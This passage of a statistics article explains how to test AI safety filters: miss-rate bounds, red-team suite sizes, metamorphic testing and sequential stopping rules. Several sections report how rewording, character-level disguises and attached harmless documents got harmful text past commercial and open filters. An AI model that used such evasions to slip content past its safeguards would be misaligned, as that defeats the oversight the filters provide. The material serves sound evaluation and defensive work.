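| 10 | 2.0% to 8.0% | 2.7% to 9.0% | 2.4% to 9.0% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals for general use because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. But a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is guaranteed to have at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate, whatever that rate is, which is a good reason to use it when the aim is to show that a miss rate is low.

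An interval can also show that a test was too small. *AusClinBench* (2026) set a bar of 95% for language models answering questions about Australian clinical policy. The best model got 127 of 137 right, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, so its true accuracy could be above or below the bar. At the same score, the test would need about 350 questions to put the whole interval below 95%. Labeling errors matter too. If two of the 127 answers had been marked right by mistake, correcting them would lower the top of the interval to 94.9%, which is below the bar.

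### Proving that misses are rare

If a filter's miss rate is u, it gets through n independent runs without a miss with probability (1 − u)^n. A clean test therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate for which this probability is below 5%. The highest rate it leaves open is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The approximation is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 200 clean runs, the miss rate could be as high as 1.5%. The table above gives 1.8% because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% error at each end.

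A test can also allow for some misses if it is longer:

| To show a miss rate below | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 runs | 93 runs | 124 runs |
| 1% | 299 runs | 473 runs | 628 runs |
| 0.1% | 2,995 runs | about 4,740 runs | about 6,290 runs |

The tester has to choose the plan in advance. A tester who plans 299 runs but extends the test to 473 if there is one miss would accept a filter with a 1% miss rate about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A sequential test can allow for such extensions.

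The same numbers apply to false alarms. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that a detector of AI-written text must check 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. It warns that documents by the same author, or from related prompts, can invalidate the calculation.

Counting repeated runs of the same input also invalidates the calculation. Suppose a filter always allows 3% of harmful inputs and always blocks the rest. A test that runs 30 harmful inputs ten times each will include none of the inputs it allows about 40% of the time (0.97^30). The test will then show 300 correct verdicts, which would wrongly suggest a miss rate below 1%. With 300 separate inputs, the chance of a clean result would be about 1 in 10,000. The 299 runs in the table must therefore be on 299 inputs,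 each picked independently from the traffic that the claim is about.

### Finding unstable inputs and clearing critical ones

Repeats are necessary when the question is about one input. If a filter misses a particular harmful request on 10% of runs, a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. If the filter misses it on 1% of runs, the tester needs 299.

Larsen suggests far fewer samples, which are enough to find the usual verdict but not occasional misses. A single response from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the verdict based on many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one sample at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, and more at high temperatures, where three samples reach only about 95% agreement.

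If a filter catches a critical input in all 59 of 59 runs, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate on that input is below 5%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact confidence intervals in the same way to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt. When none of the sampled replies is harmful, the lower end of the interval is zero, so the test can't distinguish a harmful reply that never happens from one that is rare. The runs also have to be independent, which at temperature zero means spreading them over different traffic conditions.

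With many critical inputs, 59 runs each are too few. If a filter missed each of 60 inputs on 5% of runs, each input would have about a 4.8% chance of 59 clean runs, and the chance that at least one would wrongly look safe is about 95%. A standard solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of inputs, which leaves 0.05/60 for each. Since 0.95^139 is just below that, each input needs 139 clean runs, for a total of 8,340 runs rather than 3,540. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) treats the general problem of bounding many rare events at once, and notes that it also arises in reliability engineering, where many components may all show zero failures.

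A developer with a limited budget could run the whole suite once or twice to estimate the average, then use the remaining runs to repeat a short list of inputs where a miss would do the most damage. The two sets of results should stay separate, because including the extra runs in the average would give the critical inputs far more weight than their share of traffic.

### Rejecting a good filter

Factories that inspect samples of goods call the probability of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk, and the probability of accepting a poor one the consumer's risk. *Optimum Multiple Sampling Plan Based on the Process Capability Index $C_{py}$* (2026) describes how an inspection plan balances these risks. The producer and consumer agree on one level of quality that should usually pass and a lower one that should usually fail, then look for a plan that meets both requirements.

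The rule "no miss in 299 runs" controls only the consumer's risk:

| True miss rate | Accepted if no miss in 299 | Accepted if at most two in 628 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

A filter with a miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% allowed, fails the 299-run test about 26% of the time. A filter with a miss rate of 0.5%, which also meets the requirement, fails 78% of the time and passes 22% of the time. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same 22% chance of passing for a rule that requires every run to be clean, with a tolerance of 1%.

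Allowing two misses in 628 runs reduces the chance of rejecting the filter with a 0.1% miss rate to about 3%, but takes roughly twice as many runs as allowing none. To accept a filter with a 0.5% miss rate 95% of the time and one with a 1% miss rate only 5% of the time, a test needs about 3,140 runs and should allow up to 22 misses. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how close the acceptable and unacceptable miss rates are. Allowing no misses keeps the test short if the filter is far better than required, but otherwise it gives the developer a reason to repeat the test until the filter passes.

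### What a clean safety test can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. The paper is about harmful outputs from AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to a filter's misses. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the failure rate is p with the hypothesis that it is p/2. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n under the first and (1 − p/2)^n under the second. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the factor by which a result with no failures should shift the odds toward the lower rate.

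| Clean trials needed to | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds of the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Multiply them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Multiply them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

If tests are limited to 100,000 trials, a test with no failures can't double the odds when p is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for bigger test suites and rely on other kinds of evidence.

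A test with no failures is sometimes stronger evidence about the failure rate than a test with one. In 520 trials, zero failures favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1. One failure also favours 0.5%, but only by about 7 to 1, because a rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average. If the rates being compared are 0.05% and 0.1%, zero failures in 520 trials favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, while one failure favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1.

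Kaur compared eight published test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts, with these requirements. A test needs at least 299 prompts to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model with a 1% failure rate under 5%, and seven of the suites have that many. None has enough to do the same for a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts. Such a model would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and 12% of the time on the largest suite.

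The audit used only the suites' sizes and assumed failure rates. As Kaur acknowledges, it also compared suites that test different things. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and the largest consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. The audit therefore shows how much a suite of each size could prove, but little about how good the suites are. The number of clean trials needed also depends on the choice to compare a failure rate with half that rate. Comparing it with a rate of almost zero would take about half as many.

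The trials must be independent and resemble real use. Kaur compared the wording of prompts and found that those within the benchmarks resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' queries. This difference is partly intended, since the benchmarks imitate attackers, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with. But a filter that shows no failures in tests on one kind of input may still fail often on another.

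When a human attacker adapts each attempt to the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one independent trial. A single skilled campaign can still provide strong evidence. If it would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one, a failed campaign shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 trials without a successful attack to match this, if the success rates were 0.1% against an unsafe system and 0.05% against a safe one.

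Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an older model, shows why testers have to state what they counted. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. As Kaur notes, this gives a failure rate per prompt, with an exact interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. It doesn't give the rate per response, because Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were judged more harmful than a refusal. The equivalent for a filter would be reporting how many inputs got through at least once in five runs, but not the total number of misses.

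### The "verification tax"

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that some properties of AI models become harder to check as the models improve. The result concerns calibration, not miss rates. Calibration is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a filter is well calibrated, 70% of the texts it gives a 70% probability of being harmful are harmful.

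The best possible method for estimating the average calibration error from m labelled cases has an error of roughly (Lε/m)^(1/3), where ε is the model's error rate and L limits how sharply the calibration error can change with confidence. The error rate is much easier to estimate, with an uncertainty of about 2√(ε(1 − ε)/m). For a model that got 16% of 14,042 benchmark questions wrong, the uncertainty was 0.6 percentage points for the error rate and 2.8 for the calibration error.

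A filter's miss rate is an ordinary error rate, so the binomial calculations in this section apply to it and the cube-root formula doesn't. If the uncertainty must stay a fixed fraction of the error rate, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of cases needed to measure it, but quadruples the number needed to measure calibration. Calibration matters to a developer who treats the filter's scores as true probabilities, for example to send human reviewers only texts with a 20% to 80% chance of being harmful.

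According to Wang, calibration errors as large as the error rate become detectable only when the number of cases times the error rate reaches about 1. A similar limit applies to misses. If a filter misses 0.01% of harmful inputs, a test of 1,000 harmful inputs will contain 0.1 misses on average and will show none about 90% of the time. Wang also proves that without correct labels, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration error, however many outputs it examines. This worst-case result doesn't rule out finding individual mistakes without labels.

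## How can a filter be tested without knowing the right verdict?

If a filter blocks a request but allows a faithful paraphrase of it, a tester can tell that at least one verdict is wrong without knowing which. Comparing a filter's verdicts on related inputs is called metamorphic testing. When verdicts are random, two single verdicts can differ by chance, so the tester has to compare how often the filter blocks each text over many runs.

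The method comes from work on programs whose answers are hard to check. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that no shorter path exists. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives different distances, it has a fault. If the shortest path goes through a point C, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must also add up to the distance from A to B.

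A metamorphic relation is a rule about how two outputs must be related when their inputs are related in a given way. The tester starts with an ordinary input, changes it to produce a second one, and checks whether the two outputs fit the rule.

### Relations for a safety filter

For a filter, the natural output to compare is the block probability. Let x be the original text and x′ the changed one.

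| Change | Relation |
|---|---|
| Rewording with the same meaning | p(x′) = p(x) |
| Translation into another language the filter supports | p(x′) = p(x) |
| Adding harmless surrounding text | p(x′) = p(x) |
| Adding plainly harmful content | p(x′) ≥ p(x) |

The first three are invariance relations, because the change should have no effect. Many other relations are possible. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 from 44 papers on software that processes language. One of them, for fake-news detectors, is that a false story joined to another story must still count as false. Similarly, a filter should block two joined texts at least as often as it blocks either one alone.

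For translation, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a multilingual benchmark by Xing and colleagues, which uses seven relations to check whether a model's safety behaviour stays consistent. It also describes JailGuard, which applies a similar idea while a product is running. JailGuard makes several altered copies of an incoming request and treats widely differing replies as a sign of an attack. Another tool, Alteron, uses relations that link two versions of the same system.

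### Early tests of moderation software

In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied metamorphic testing to systems that detect abuse, spam and pornography. They first had people read 2,000 messages from real users. The readers judged that 1,476 were toxic and that 121 of those were deliberately disguised. The researchers derived eleven relations from the disguises, covering changes to characters, words and whole sentences. Each change should leave a toxic message recognizably toxic, so the system should still flag it.

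They tested commercial systems from Google, Baidu and Huawei, along with two research models. The most effective kind of change for each commercial system got 83.9% of toxic messages past Google's, about half past Baidu's and 82.5% past Huawei's. The highest rate for the research models was 91.2%. The rates varied widely, and some kinds of change got nothing past Baidu's or Huawei's system.

The researchers then trained their own abuse detector on 300 altered messages that it had missed. Before this training, between 12% and 81% of altered messages got past the detector, depending on the kind of change. Afterwards, no more than 5.9% got past for any kind, and accuracy on ordinary messages hardly changed (91.5% before and 91.2% after). But the second test used the same kinds of change as the training, so it doesn't show how the detector would handle new ones. The systems are also several years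 old, and their error rates are weak evidence about current LLM filters.

### Rewording replies

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open filters from the Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. They had a small language model reword chatbot replies and then remove any rewording that changed the meaning. Each filter gave every version a safety score from 0 to 1, with scores below 0.5 counted as unsafe. They then counted how often at least one rewording of a reply got a different label from the original.

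| Score of the original reply | Replies with at least one changed label |
|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 (confidently safe) | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 24% to 83% |
| 0 to 0.25 (confidently unsafe) | 36% to 75% |

Changes in the middle group are unsurprising, since a small shift can move a score across the threshold. The last row is more worrying because it means a filter could rate a reply as clearly unsafe and still accept a reworded version. The figures in this row include 50%, 60% and 75%, which may mean that some groups were small. The measure also rises with the number of rewordings per reply, just as the share of inputs whose verdict changes at least once rises with the number of runs.

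To make the filters more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos trained them to give all versions of a reply the same score. This requires choosing a target score but no human labels. When the target was the average of the versions' scores, the filters became very consistent, partly because they moved towards calling everything safe. Their accuracy on a separate test with human labels fell.

The method that worked better sets the target according to how the scores are spread. If most versions score low and a few score much higher, the target is near the 25th percentile, so that the few high scores don't pull the others up. For example, the average of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.95 is 0.40, but the target is 0.15. If a few scores are much lower than the rest, the target is near the 75th percentile, and if the spread is symmetrical, it is near the 40th.

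With these targets, the variation in scores between versions fell by about 58%, and accuracy rose for five of the six filters. The training also helped with styles it hadn't included, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, but not always. Labels changed less often for replies that the filters had rated confidently unsafe, but in three of the six filters they changed more often for replies rated confidently safe.

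### Adding harmless documents

Harmless surrounding text can also change a filter's verdict. She and colleagues found this when they attached Wikipedia passages to harmful requests. They also tested the filters on 54,179 replies, presenting each reply once with the plain request and once with the request and the passages. The verdict changed 8.4% of the time.

This rate of change can be measured without labels, but it can't show whether the changes made the filter better or worse. So she and her colleagues hand-labelled 150 of the changed verdicts on replies, and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong.

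The passages seemed to push the filters towards allowing text. On harmful requests, most of the changes were from block to allow, so the filters missed more of them. On 1,569 harmless requests, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, and two-thirds of those changes were also from block to allow, so there were fewer false alarms.

Neither of two simple remedies solved the problem. Having gpt-oss-120b reason for longer lowered its rate of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on replies. Telling the filters to ignore the passages made three of the five more consistent on requests, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were from right to wrong.

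### When the verdicts are random

Suppose a filter blocks a harmful request with probability 0.9 and a paraphrase of it with the same probability, so the invariance relation holds exactly. If the tester runs each text once, the verdicts will still differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), as often as two runs of the same text would. A test of 1,000 such pairs would report about 180 false violations.

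The 2026 survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* notes that many studies run each input only once or a few times. It calls for repeated runs and significance tests, and lists how to design relations for random systems as an open problem.

The choice of original texts can also create false violations. *MTTM* altered only messages that the system had already flagged, which is reasonable if the system always gives the same verdict. But if a filter blocks each harmful text 90% of the time, about 10% of the flagged texts would pass when resubmitted unchanged, and the tester would wrongly count these as errors. The tester can avoid this by running the originals again alongside the altered versions and comparing only the new runs.

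### Comparing block rates

Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer introduced statistical metamorphic testing, a method for testing programs whose output is random. According to Yoo's *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, the tester runs the original and the changed input many times each, then uses a statistical test to check whether the two sets of outputs fit the relation.

Suppose a filter blocks the original on 19 of 20 runs and a paraphrase on 12 of 20, so nine of the 40 verdicts are "allow". If the rewording had no effect, those nine would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40 runs, and the probability that at least eight would fall on the same text is about 0.02. This is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, and it is fairly strong evidence that the rewording changed the block probability.

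Only a fall in the block probability violates the relation about adding harmful content, so a one-sided test is enough. With the same counts, its p-value would be about 0.01.

The tester should alternate between the original text and its paraphrase, so that a change in server traffic isn't mistaken for an effect of the wording. The tester should also save one paraphrase and reuse it in every run.

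If the filter gives scores, comparing those uses more of the information in each run. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a permutation test that works for almost any kind of output. For scores, the tester calculates the difference between the two averages, then shuffles the scores between the two groups at random, say 9,999 times, and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is

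(1 + the number of shuffles with a difference at least as large) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

Rauba and colleagues apply this to whole written answers by measuring how similar the answers are in meaning. Their method would suit a test of the full product, where a paraphrase might change the main model's reply as well as the filter's verdict.

### When no difference appears

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the relation holds. If a paraphrase lowers the block probability from 0.95 to 0.60, a test with 20 runs of each text detects the drop about 72% of the time. If the probability falls only to 0.85, which still triples the miss rate, the same test detects the drop about 7% of the time.

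In *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*, Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007) similarly criticize earlier work on random programs for controlling either the risk of rejecting a correct program or the risk of accepting a faulty one, but not both. They consider accepting a faulty program the more serious error, and the same seems true for a safety filter.

One proposed solution is to reverse the starting assumption, so that the tester assumes the program is faulty and accepts it only if the data show otherwise. For a filter, the tester would assume that a paraphrase lowers the block probability by at least 10 percentage points, then look for evidence that the drop is smaller. If the true probability is 0.95 for both texts, an 80% chance of finding that evidence requires 60 to 70 runs of each. That many runs is manageable for a few critical inputs but burdensome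 for a whole test suite.

### Testing many pairs

If a tester checks 100 pairs, the Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value at which a pair counts as a violation from 0.05 to 0.0005. When each text is run 20 times and the filter blocks the original 19 times, the pair then counts as a violation only if the filter blocks the paraphrase eight times or fewer, so the earlier result of 12 blocks no longer qualifies.

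A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of reported violations that are due to chance. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/100, and reports the first k pairs. For example, if the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.004, the tester reports at least ten pairs, because the limit for position 10 is 0.005. This method suits a search for problems to investigate, where a few mistaken reports do little harm.

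A tester can learn whether a kind of change affects the filter in general by running each original and its variant once, as long as they count block-to-allow and allow-to-block flips separately. If the change has no effect, the two kinds of flip are equally likely, however much the verdicts vary, because each has probability p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the filter blocks the input.

Suppose the test has 1,000 pairs and every original has a block probability of 0.95.

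| Block probability of the variants | Block to allow | Allow to block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 48 | about 48 |
| 0.85 | about 143 | about 43 |

The second row would be very strong evidence of an effect, although 20 runs of a single pair would usually fail to detect the same drop. The comparison needs no labels, and it also helps to rule out chance as the explanation in the study of retrieved documents. She and colleagues found that about 90% of Llama Guard 4's changed verdicts on harmful requests went from block to allow. Random variation alone would have produced roughly equal numbers in both directions.

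An overall count can hide effects that cancel out, though. Translation may make the filter stricter on some topics and looser on others, so it makes sense to count changes in each direction separately for each category of harm.

### When the relation is false

A more basic problem is that the change may have altered the meaning, so the filter may be right to treat the two texts differently. In one of Pinneri and Louizos's examples, Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 when "Don't let anyone in" was reworded as "Prevent any unauthorized access". But the first sentence excludes everyone and the second only people without permission, so a higher score may be justified.

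The model that checked the rewordings often made mistakes. In a standard set of sentence pairs, people had rated only 64% of the pairs it called equivalent as very similar. Counting only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but it then found just 6.5% of the very similar pairs. These figures probably understate its accuracy in the study, because only about a quarter of the standard pairs were very similar, whereas most texts written as paraphrases should be.

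Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 of their relations on tasks such as answering questions and judging the sentiment of a text. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The researchers checked 967 violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, most often because the change had altered the text too much or too little. In one case, an intended misspelling made the word "capital" unrecognizable.

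A filter's verdicts are easier to compare than free-form answers, which removes one source of these mistakes, but it is just as easy to change a text's meaning by accident. *MTTM* had two people rate 1,100 altered messages for toxicity, and the average was 4.51 out of 5. That supports the relations in general but doesn't show how many messages had stopped being toxic. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used 14 relations to test five commercial systems, warns that a heavily altered audio clip may also no longer be toxic.

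In mathematics, a tester can often prove a relation, as with the shortest path. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) contrasts such relations with the usual ones, which people guess, collect from examples or gather from crowds. Nearly all relations for a safety filter are of the second kind. Even harmless surrounding text can change the right verdict, since a threat means something different inside a novel's plot summary.

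Running the filter more times can measure more precisely how differently it treats two texts, but it can't show whether the filter should treat them differently. People have to compare the texts, ideally before anyone sees the verdicts, and discard the pairs whose meanings differ. This is often easier than labelling them with the right verdict, because people may agree that two requests mean the same thing even if they disagree about whether to block them.

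### Filters that are consistently wrong

A filter that allows everything or blocks everything satisfies every relation in the table above. More realistically, a filter that doesn't recognize a type of fraud may allow a request for help with it in any wording and any language.

In the tests by Cho and colleagues, the model answered the original text wrongly in about 37% of cases. The relation still held in nearly three-quarters of those cases, usually because the model also got the changed text wrong. Checking the relations also revealed errors that the labels on the original texts could not. In about 11% of all tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, often because the answer to the changed text was wrong.

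Training a filter for consistency can make it much more consistent but barely more accurate. Pinneri and Louizos trained the smaller ShieldGemma model this way, and the share of labels that changed when replies were reworded fell from 35% to 6.5%, averaged across the three groups of replies. Its accuracy on the separate human-labelled test rose only from 48% to 49%.

Labels and relations therefore work best together. If people have labelled 200 requests and confirmed that five rewordings of each keep its meaning, the labels apply to all 1,000 rewordings. The tester can measure misses and false alarms on these, although 1,000 unrelated requests would give more information. Adding plainly harmful content to unlabelled text also produces a known verdict, because the filter should block the result whatever the original was. A filter that allows everything would satisfy the relation p(x′) ≥ p(x),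 but it would fail this test every time.

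## When can testing stop early?

Testers can stop as soon as the results are clear enough, provided they use a sequential test, which is designed for early stopping. If they check a fixed-size test after every run and stop at the first good result, they will accept poor filters more often than the stated error rate allows. A sequential test controls the error rates and takes roughly half as many runs on average as a fixed-size test.

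### Why repeated checking misleads

If a test has a 5% error rate, a filter that should fail has a 1 in 20 chance of passing by luck. A tester who keeps adding runs and checking again until the filter passes gives it more chances to do so, which raises the overall chance of a wrong pass above 5%.

Fixed-size plans for showing a miss rate below 1% allow no misses in 299 runs, one in 473, two in 628 or three in 773. A tester who uses just one of these plans will accept a filter with a 1% miss rate about 5% of the time. Trying all four in turn, and extending the test each time the filter fails, raises that to about 11%.

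Checking results more often raises the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies comparing two groups that didn't differ. When the researcher checked 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, they reported a difference in 37.6% of the studies. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to get such a p-value eventually, even if there is no difference.

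Clinical trials often allow early stopping by planning a few checks in advance and making each one stricter. With five equally spaced checks, one common rule requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to benchmark results for 206 models that read both images and text. Stopping once the confidence interval had narrowed to ±2.5 percentage points reduced the amount of testing by 80%. But this gives a less precise estimate than the full benchmark, and ±2.5 points is too wide to be useful for a miss rate near 1%. The method also assumes that the results roughly follow a normal distribution, which they often don't when misses are rare.

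### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that lets the tester check the results after every run. The tester first chooses a miss rate low enough to accept, one high enough to reject, and a limit on each kind of error. Here the miss rates are 1% and 3%, and both error limits are 5%.

After each run on a new harmful input, the tester compares how likely the result is under the two rates. A miss is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%. A block is slightly less likely, by a factor of 0.97/0.99. Multiplying these factors over all the runs gives the likelihood ratio, and it is easier to add their logarithms:

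L = 1.099 × (number of misses) − 0.0204 × (number of blocks).

The tester rejects the filter if L reaches the upper limit, accepts it if L reaches the lower limit, and otherwise runs another input. The limits depend only on α, the allowed chance of rejecting a filter with the good rate, and β, the allowed chance of accepting one with the bad rate. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the upper limit as ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower limit as ln(β/(1 − α)). If α and β are both 5%, the limits are +2.944 and −2.944.

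| Misses so far | Reject if they all came within | Otherwise accept after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not possible | 145 runs |
| 1 | not possible | 200 runs |
| 2 | not possible | 254 runs |
| 3 | 20 runs | 309 runs |
| 4 | 75 runs | 364 runs |
| 5 | 129 runs | 419 runs |

Each miss costs about 55 more runs, because it takes about 54 blocks to cancel it out.

Wald estimated the average length of the test by dividing the average final value of L by its average change per run. If the true rate is 1%, L ends near −2.944 in 95% of tests and near +2.944 in the other 5%, for an average of −2.65. Each run changes L by 0.01 × 1.099 − 0.99 × 0.0204 = −0.0092 on average, so the test takes about 290 runs. The same calculation gives about 200 runs if the true rate is 3%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 490 runs by the normal approximation.

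Wald's formula slightly underestimates the average number of runs because it assumes that L stops exactly at a limit. A single miss adds 1.099 to L, so L usually overshoots the upper limit. A more exact calculation gives averages of about 295 and 230 runs. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) explains that the overshoot also makes the actual error rates differ from the planned ones. In this example, the test wrongly rejects a filter with a 1% miss rate about 4% of the time instead of the planned 5%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low as this test's actual error rates needs fewer runs on average at either of the two chosen miss rates.

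### What acceptance means

Accepting the filter supports the claim that its miss rate is below 3%, but doesn't show that the rate is 1%. It means that the results fit a rate of 1% much better than a rate of 3%. The test would accept a filter with a rate of 3% or more at most about 5% of the time.

If the true rate lies between the two chosen rates, the filter could go either way:

| True miss rate | Chance of acceptance | Average number of runs |
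|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 99% | 200 |
| 1% | 96% | 295 |
| 1.5% | 77% | 410 |
| 2% | 40% | 410 |
| 3% | 5% | 230 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 95 |

The test is quickest when the filter is clearly good or clearly bad, and slowest when the miss rate is near 1.8%, where the evidence from misses and blocks cancels out on average. A single test can take longer than the fixed-size one, and the rule doesn't limit its length. The tester should therefore set a maximum in advance, such as 1,000 runs. If the test reaches the maximum without a decision, the cautious choice is to reject the filter, because this can't increase the chance of accepting a poor one.

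A sequential test can take longer than a fixed one. If the only aim is to show a miss rate below 3%, a fixed plan needs 99 runs without a miss, while Wald's test needs 145. But a filter with a 1% miss rate would fail the fixed plan 63% of the time. Wald's test needs the extra 46 runs because it allows testing to continue after a miss.

### Betting against a hypothesis

Wald's test requires the tester to choose the stopping rule in advance. A newer method, which uses e-values, lets the tester stop at any time and for any reason. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines e-values as numbers that are never negative and average at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

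An e-value is easiest to understand as winnings in a game. Suppose a tester starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that a filter misses at least 3% of harmful inputs. Each block multiplies the tester's money by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.021, and each miss divides it by three. If the miss rate is exactly 3%, the average multiplier is

0.97 × (0.99/0.97) + 0.03 × (1/3) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1,

so the tester gains nothing on average. If the rate is higher, the tester loses money on average. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the miss rate is below 3%.

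The tester can accept the filter once the $1 has grown to $20. This rule keeps the error rate at or below 5%. Suppose the hypothesis is true and the tester always stops on reaching $20. The bets are then fair or unfavourable, so no stopping rule can raise the tester's average final amount above $1. If the tester reached $20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would bring the average above 0.05 × $20 = $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the tester checks. This result is called Ville's inequality.

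If the filter misses nothing, the money reaches $20 after 147 runs, almost the same number as in Wald's test, because the multipliers are the same. Unlike in Wald's test, the tester can stop if the testing budget runs out when the money is at $8, and continue from $8 if more funding arrives a month later. Neither decision affects the 5% guarantee, as long as the filter hasn't changed.

False results are usually rarer than the guarantee allows. In the simulation by Patra and Jha, the e-value method gave a false result in 2.2% of studies after 100 checks. One reason is that a test often ends before the money reaches $20, and the money left at that point still counts towards the average of $1. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calculates exactly how much this lowers the rate of false results.

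The size of the bets affects the speed of the test but not its validity. A tester who expects a miss rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, and bets accordingly, reaches $20 after only 102 clean runs. But a miss then divides the money by 30, and recovering the loss takes about 116 more clean runs.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. A tester can therefore check the interval after every run and stop when it is narrow enough. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs a confidence sequence from imaginary bets, starting with a separate $1 to bet against each possible value. After each run, the interval keeps the values for which the bettor still has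 less than $20.

A confidence sequence gives wider intervals than a fixed-size test. After 299 runs without a miss, a fixed-size test gives an upper bound of 1.0% on the miss rate. The confidence sequence gives an upper bound of about 1.5% if the tester spreads the bets over a range of low miss rates averaging about 1%.

When a test stops early, a confidence sequence summarizes the result better than the raw miss rate. Wald's test can reject a filter after three misses in 20 runs, a measured rate of 15%, even if the true rate is 3%. Such early rejections are partly bad luck, so the measured rate tends to overstate the true rate.

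### Stopping when the estimate is precise

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a Bayesian program from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The program updates a range of likely values for the success rate as results come in, and stops testing when that range is narrower than a chosen width. In three tests with right-or-wrong answers, each with about 2,000 planned runs, it would have saved 59% to 84% of the runs and changed the estimates by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

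These savings would probably be smaller for a good filter. The tests used a target width of 5 points, which is too wide to separate a miss rate of 1% from one of 3%. To be more cautious about rare events, the program multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target, but only when the measured success rate is below 1%. If a tester records each correct block as a success, a filter with a 99.5% success rate doesn't get this adjustment. The tester would need to record each miss as a "success" instead.

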